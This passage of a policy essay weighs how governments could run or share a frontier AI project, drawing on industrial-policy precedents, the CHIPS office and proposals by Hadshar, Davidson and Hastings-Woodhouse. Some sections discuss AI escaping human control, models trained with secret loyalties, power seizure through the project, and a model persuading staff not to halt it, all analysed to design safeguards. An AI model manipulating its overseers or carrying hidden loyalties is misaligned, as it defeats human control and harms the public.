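Joint ventures are easiest to govern when the members contribute similar amounts. Canada, Germany, Japan and other countries without a frontier developer meet this condition, and could share an AI company on terms like those of Airbus. A project that includes the United States would be less balanced, since the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that the country has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the European Union 5 per cent. A dominant country will sometimes accept limits anyway, as the United States did in Intelsat, but communications satellites were unlikely to make it much more powerful than its partners.

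Members also need to be able to divide what they gain, which an AI project only partly allows. The project can pay dividends, as the International Center for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* proposes, and every member can use the same model at once. Control of the model is harder to divide. The host can at any time cut off a member that only has access over the internet, while a member with its own copy can leave the project and use the model as it likes. This problem was milder for Intelsat's members because nobody could copy a satellite.

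The last condition is that the project can tolerate delay, which frontier AI training cannot. CERN's members could wait three extra years for a collider, and the Airbus governments waited 20 years for a profit. Even Intelsat, the fastest of the four, needed two years of negotiation after Congress acted. In that time, a leading AI developer that tripled its spending on compute every year would be spending nine times as much. Governments that want a joint project therefore have reason to do as Intelsat did and start with a small group, sign a temporary agreement, and order equipment before the negotiations end.

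## Official competence, security and the abuse of power

Treaties and voting rules can settle who owns a centralised project, but officials have to supervise it every day. They must know enough about frontier training to notice when a developer is mistaken or hiding something, and feel secure enough in their jobs to refuse its requests. An exclusive project would also give these officials and the politicians above them unusual power, so somebody must be able to stop them from abusing it.

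### Close to firms but able to refuse them

The political scientist Chalmers Johnson gave the classic account of such officials in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982). Japan's industry ministry recruited through an examination that only about one candidate in forty passed, and most of its leaders had studied law at the University of Tokyo. They joined straight from university and rose by seniority. The minister was a politician, but the officials decided most other promotions and drafted the laws they wanted. Johnson thought this independence let the ministry plan for the long term.

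MITI learned about industry through advisory councils, where officials met executives and academics, and through its retired staff. Officials usually left in their early fifties, and many took senior posts in companies they had supervised. This kept the ministry well informed but gave officials a reason not to offend future employers.

The sociologist Peter Evans called the ideal "embedded autonomy", meaning that officials are close enough to firms to be informed and independent enough to refuse them. In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995) he compared how Brazil, India and South Korea built computer industries. India's senior civil servants had passed a very hard examination, but they had little contact with business and changed jobs too often to learn an industry. Brazil had some excellent agencies, but each new president could fill thousands of posts, so careers depended on political connections.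 South Korea came closest to combining contact with independence.

Evans and the economist James Rauch later had experts rate the civil services of 35 developing countries on recruitment by merit and predictable careers. Countries with higher ratings grew faster between 1970 and 1990. The experts already knew which countries had done well, so they may have rated those countries too highly.

Able officials can still choose badly. MITI's officials had nearly every advantage on Johnson's list, yet they would have kept Honda out of the car market. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) describes a similar weakness in Soviet planning. The planners could manage standardised production but struggled when technology became uncertain, because they had no benchmarks for judging factories.

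### How quickly a government can build an office

The United States had no agency like MITI in August 2022, when the CHIPS and Science Act provided $39 billion for chip factories and $11 billion for research. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS for America Leadership* (2022) named Michael Schmidt director of the new CHIPS Program Office in September. Schmidt recalls being its first employee in Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?*, an interview with three of the office's founders. The office published its rules for applicants in February 2023 and had about 100 staff by June.

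The office then had to bargain with some of the world's largest companies. The makers of the most advanced chips asked for roughly $75 billion between them and settled for about $25 billion. Opening requests are partly bluff, so the office did not save the whole difference, but it was clearly able to refuse companies. It signed its first binding award in September 2024, according to GAO, and had awarded $34 billion by the time the administration changed in January 2025.

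Congress had made this easier. The law set aside 2 per cent of the factory money, $780 million, for running the programme. It also let the office pay up to 25 specialists as much as the vice-president earns, currently $284,600. Sara Meyers, the office's first chief operating officer, writes in the Roosevelt Institute's *Staff Up Quickly and Competently* that special authority to bypass normal procedures cut the average hiring time to 67 days, compared with about 100 across the government. Schmidt could start immediately because his job did not need Senate approval, which took an average of 192 days under President Biden, according to the Foreign Affairs article *A Playbook for Industrial Policy*.

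The office mixed career civil servants with people from finance and industry. It investigated recruits' financial interests before offering them jobs and made them sell broad categories of shares. The recruits knew the industry through their contacts, and these rules protected some of their independence.

Most of this evidence comes from people who ran the office and have reason to be proud of it. They count more than $600 billion of announced private investment as a success, but companies would have built some of those factories anyway. The Commerce Department's inspector general noted that the office had never completed a full workforce plan, which officials blamed on the rush. Still, the office is good evidence that a rich government can assemble a capable negotiating team within a year. Supervising frontier training would be harder, because an official can confirm that a factory exists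 by visiting the site, but checking whether a model is safe takes specialists who could earn far more building models.

### Pay, information and budgets

Ordinary federal salaries are capped at $195,200 and senior officials' salaries at $250,600, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000. These figures come from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Trump administration. Even the highest salary at the CHIPS office would be little more than half that median. AI employees who join the government must also sell most of their shares in private technology companies, even though they may expect those shares to become much more valuable.

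A project could hire its researchers through a contractor, as the Manhattan Project did, and pay them market salaries, but the officials who check the contractor's work would still be on government pay. Some experts will accept less money to do something important for a year or two. The US Tech Force, a federal programme for 1,000 technical specialists at a time, attracted 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Mahmood also proposes a reserve of experts who work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. They would bring recent knowledge, but an official who still works for a developer would find it hard to refuse that developer's requests.

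Officials also depend on developers for information. The executive order in force until January 2025 required companies to disclose safety tests, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it did not specify which tests to run or which capabilities to report. A company could therefore comply fully while avoiding tests that might reveal dangers it did not want to find. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own testing body, has no permanent basis in law. Officials need testers who can run models themselves, and the computers to run them on, or they will learn mainly what developers choose to show them.

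Budgeting is also slow. US agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before the financial year begins. If the leading developers triple their spending on compute every year, a request that matches their spending when officials write it will be about a fifth of that spending when the year starts (1/3^1.5) and a sixteenth when it ends (1/3^2.5). The Pentagon must also label money as research, procurement or maintenance, although updating software involves all three at once. Mahmood reports that this routinely delays AI purchases by months. Congress could give a project several years' money at the start, as it did for CHIPS, and let managers move it between uses, but this would also give them more freedom to waste it.

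### When the government changes

One party governed Japan from 1955 to 1993, and President Park ruled South Korea from 1961 until his assassination in 1979, so officials in both countries could expect a policy to last. A five-year American project would go through at least two congressional elections and one presidential election. A midterm election can change who approves the project's budget while the same administration continues to run it. The midterms of November 2026, for example, filled every House seat and about a third of Senate seats, but the president's term runs until January 2029.

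A government can hire experts faster if it skips job protections, but a new president can then dismiss them quickly. In 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency dismissed 40 of the CHIPS office's staff. It could do so easily because the special hiring route that had brought them in so fast also kept them on probation for two years. Mahmood criticises job protections for making officials hard to dismiss, but Johnson and Evans thought much the same protections made officials independent.

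Research suffered most. ExecutiveGov reported that the Commerce Department cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the programme's $11 billion for research. Factory awards mostly survived. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) counted 49 projects at 24 companies, nine of them added since July 2025, and Manufacturing Dive reports that $13.1 billion has already been paid out. But the department amended its agreements with 14 companies. Signed contracts and half-built factories are evidently harder to abandon than research programmes. An AI project's data centres might survive a change of president for the same reason, while its safety research and supervisory team would be easier to cut.

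A programme can also continue without anyone competent to oversee it. The Energy Department's Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations has lost the staff it needs to oversee about $27 billion of projects, according to NOTUS's *The Energy Department Is Failing to Meet Oversight Requirements, Congress' Watchdog Says*. If an AI project lost its supervisors, continuing the training would be more dangerous than cancelling the project.

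A policy that Congress writes into law is harder to reverse than an executive order, but Congress still has to keep funding it. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* raises the question of whether Congress should fund chip factories beyond the 2026 financial year. Complete protection from politics would be undesirable, because voters cannot control officials whom politicians cannot remove.

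### Shareholder, customer and regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it regulates the company strictly. On paper,

cost to the state = its share of the company × the company's value × the proportional fall in value

Suppose the state owns 10 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion, and a new safety rule would reduce that value by 5 per cent. The rule would cost the state $5 billion. If the state owned the whole company, the cost would be $50 billion, and the finance ministry would have a strong reason to oppose the rule.

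Government shareholdings can also distort policy. The US government holds a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives it special powers over some decisions, and it used those powers to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, as Adam Thierer recounts in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). With similar powers over an AI developer, politicians could keep a data centre open in a politically important district or press for changes to a model's answers. The Commerce Department now considers whether a company will give it shares when it sets CHIPS awards, which may not help it choose the best factory.

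A government that is also a customer has a separate conflict of interest. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its model Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic had too little computing capacity to serve new customers as well as the government. A regulator should care about the first reason, but the second is a buyer's concern about its own supply. No law gave the White House power to block access, so nobody had to say which reason mattered more. Anthropic could have refused, but that might have worsened its already poor relationship with the White House.

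Kalash suggests several ways to separate these roles. A public wealth fund, rather than a ministry that buys or regulates AI, would hold the shares. Government contracts would go through open tenders, and the competition authorities would keep all their powers. The state would also promise no automatic rescue if the company failed. These rules are sensible for a small holding, but they would do little in an exclusive project, because even with the shares in a fund, the government would still have only one supplier, which it could neither replace nor allow to go bankrupt.

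### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared a single Western AGI project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They call it a rough research note and have limited confidence in its conclusions. It is still the most careful treatment of the question, partly because they consider what the alternative to a merger would be.

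A merger would end most racing among Western developers. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, since teams inside the merged project could still compete, and regulation could restrain racing between separate companies. Competition also encourages some safety work. Companies examine rivals' models for faults and publish safety research to look more responsible.

Merging American developers could lengthen or shorten their lead over China. Suppose American companies would reach some dangerous level of capability in 36 months and Chinese ones in 48, a lead of 12 months. If a merger brings the American date forward to 30 months and China does not react, the lead grows to 18 months, and the project can use part of it for a pause. But if China merges its own developers and gets there in 38 months, the lead falls to 8 months and both countries reach the dangerous level sooner. Bureaucracy might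 also slow the American project. Even with a longer lead, leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause.

It is also uncertain whether a single project would reduce the risk of model weights being stolen. It would have fewer security systems for a spy to break into and more government help in defending them, but it would also be a more valuable target. Suppose each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance a year of losing its best model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9^5), so a single project would be safer even if it attracted much heavier attacks. But if the government helped every company reduce its risk to 2 per cent, the combined risk would be about 10 per cent, which would be harder for a single project to beat. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why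 the government could not protect several companies, though they add that they are not security experts.

They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. A single project would have no rival with the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. Someone inside might train its models to have a secret loyalty to one person or group, and few outsiders could detect it. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the government.

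Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is probably harmful overall, because they expect it to do little about the other risks. They think China would respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the weights, and that regulation could prevent the worst racing at home. They have also seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

Their conclusion depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10 per cent. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a tenth but raise the risk of dictatorship by 2 percentage points, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the initial risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent would reject the merger, because it removes 1 point of risk and adds 2. Someone who puts it at 40 per cent would accept the merger, because it removes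 4 points and adds 2.

Hadshar and Davidson list other ways they could be wrong. Good regulation of several companies may be politically impossible, China may lack the chips to respond, or someone may design a single project with reliable safeguards. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

### Replies

Some people answer that one project is inevitable, so governments should build a good one early. Training is becoming so expensive that only one developer may be able to afford it, or the first to automate AI research may leave the others behind. Hadshar and Davidson reply that if revenue is more than double the cost of training, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. To limit a leader's advantage, the government could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective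 compute of its best model. Effective compute counts better methods as well as computing power. At the growth rates used earlier, rivals would be about 11 months behind. Enforcing the sale would be difficult, and each extra copy of the weights would increase the risk of theft.

Supporters of a single project also doubt that competing companies can keep their safety promises. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing without fear of being overtaken by a domestic rival. That is a serious advantage, but binding rules for every company would provide much of it, and a foreign rival could still put the project under the same pressure.

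To guard against the concentration of power, MacAskill proposes that a coalition of democracies run the project instead of one government. Suppose that each of his nine founding countries has a one-in-ten chance of coming under leaders who would abuse the project. A project run by the United States alone would carry that one-in-ten risk. If six founders have to unlock the model together, and the countries' risks are independent, the chance that at least six come under such leaders is only about 1 in 16,000. In practice the risks would not be independent, since a political movement or a crisis can spread across borders. The host could also copy the weights while the model was running. The coalition would therefore protect well against abuse by its smaller members but much less well against abuse by the United States.

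Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, object mainly to secrecy and military control. They want an open, civilian programme like Apollo, with public money for safety research, energy, education and unfashionable approaches to AI. They think a secret project would concentrate power and make people distrust AI, much as the association with weapons damaged nuclear energy. Their programme might be worth having for its own sake, but it would leave private developers in place and could not slow them down. Its openness would also make it hard to protect dangerous models from theft.

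### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but proposes seven features to make a US government project safer. Most are borrowed from existing institutions.

| Feature | How it would work | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Staff report at fixed intervals, after set increases in compute and when a model shows a listed ability; dissenters can argue anonymously through a representative | CRITIC, the US system for urgent intelligence; dissent panels at the nuclear regulator |
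| Pauses | Any technical employee can have a training run halted; longer halts need senior approval | The cord with which Toyota workers stop a production line |
| Expert board | Civilian experts approve or forbid larger runs and new internal uses of models | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team looks for failures in safety work; another only estimates the risk | Special inspectors general |
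| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate body tracks China's progress and plans for stolen weights, threats of war and an internal coup | The Pentagon's former Office of Net Assessment |
| Verification | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey limits on training | US and Soviet experts' joint nuclear test experiment of 1988 |
| Limits on automated research | The board decides how much authority and speed AI may have in AI research | None |

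Several details address problems specific to AI. The person who carries out emergency halts would have no contact with the model, in case it could talk them out of it. The intelligence body would be separate from the developers, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. Automated research would be limited because people would need at least thirty times as many hours to review work that arrives thirty times faster.

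Before each new stage, a supermajority of the board would have to accept the staff's evidence of safety. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet produce such evidence for models much more capable than today's, so a project that followed the rules would probably have to stop for long periods.

The study based these features partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer prepared topics but could follow up on the answers. The study does not report how many experts were interviewed, how they were selected or what they were asked, so readers cannot tell whether most of them support the list or whether anyone opposed it. The features are better read as one researcher's well-informed proposal than as survey evidence.

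The study also leaves the concentration of power largely outside its scope. Its rules would help honest leaders avoid an accident, but they would do less to stop a leader who wanted to misuse the project, because that leader could appoint loyalists to the board and the audit team.

### Thierer's objection and the case for public control

Thierer rejects government control in every form, from small shareholdings to full ownership. He expects officials to protect favoured companies, slow innovation, weaken the United States against foreign competitors and interfere with what people can say and read. His best evidence is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn argued that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies it already supervises. When President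 Carter put him in charge of the board, Kahn found it so attached to the existing airlines that he helped abolish it. In the 40 years before deregulation in 1978, the board licensed no new major national airline.

An exclusive AI project would go further than that board, since there would be no second company. Thierer's argument about speech is also strong. If everyone relied on one state-controlled model, officials could shape what millions of people learned by changing its answers, and users would have nothing to compare them with. Both objections are weaker if competing companies adapt and sell the project's models. They are weaker still when he applies them to passive shareholdings, which give a government no say over training or answers.

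His alternative is taxes and general regulation, which may be enough for job losses or unequal wealth. It is less convincing for the dangers that lead people to propose a central project, because he does not explain how companies would protect their models from a foreign intelligence service or stop racing when each gains by going faster.

The case for public control also rests on who should decide. Mythos appears to have abilities that matter for national security, and Transformer argues that a private company should not decide alone how to release them. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. This supports public authority over dangerous decisions, but a government can exercise that authority by licensing several companies under a clear law, without owning the only developer.

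### Checks that do not depend on a rival

Competitors watch one another without needing anyone's permission, but a single project has no competitors. Its internal rules last only as long as its leaders keep them, because the project would not lose customers or fall behind if they dropped the rules.

Congress's control of the budget is the most powerful check that would remain, but it works only if Congress knows what it is funding. The Manhattan Project's managers hid their spending from most members of Congress. A project that sold AI services might not need Congress's money. The founding law could require it to pay its income to the Treasury and request a new budget every year. Slow budgets would again be a problem, but the delay may be worth accepting to keep this control.

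Independent watchdogs are easier to remove. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 and, in June, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, on which the project's expert board is modeled. Congress could allow dismissal only for misconduct, though courts might not uphold that limit. Judges can also stop unlawful acts, but only if someone learns of them and can bring a case.

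The project's own staff would know the most, and they could refuse orders, resign or tell Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the law to protect anyone who speaks out in the reasonable belief that doing so would make a catastrophe less likely. An exclusive project weakens this check, because an employee who leaves cannot do frontier work elsewhere in the country. Automation would weaken it further. A leader who needs 1,000 researchers to cooperate risks objections from any of them, but one whose AI systems do most of the research may need only a few loyal engineers. Limiting automated research would therefore protect against coups as well as accidents.

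Outside access would be harder to take away quietly. The law could give several companies the right to adapt the project's models, and independent testers the right to examine them for secret loyalties. Many people would then notice at once if the project withheld a model, but they would still need Congress, the courts or a foreign government with control over part of the hardware to do anything about it.

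### Long careers and firms that need the state

Embedded autonomy depended first on skilled officials. A rich government can partly meet that condition for AI. The CHIPS office recruited able people quickly, but it needed fewer than 200 and did not have to compete with AI salaries for the hardest jobs. Officials can also have contact with firms, but this will inform them properly only if they can test what developers tell them.

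Government experts in the United States are not protected from politicians, because a new president can dismiss them and cancel the research. Germany and Japan have more permanent civil services but no frontier developer for their officials to supervise. Britain also has a permanent civil service, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the American company Alphabet owns it.

Officials in Japan and South Korea could refuse firms' requests because firms needed currency or credit from the state. Evans found that this power shrank as Korean companies grew rich enough to do without help. The leading AI developers already have enough money to do without state funding, though they may still need the government for chips, electricity and security.

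The industrial policy record is least useful on the abuse of power. South Korea's planners were independent of business under a military dictatorship, but this did nothing to restrain the dictator. The steelworks and shipyards they built could make a ruler richer and more popular, but could not replace the soldiers and officials he needed to stay in power. Advanced AI might replace some of those people, and no past industrial programme shows how to control a government with that capability.
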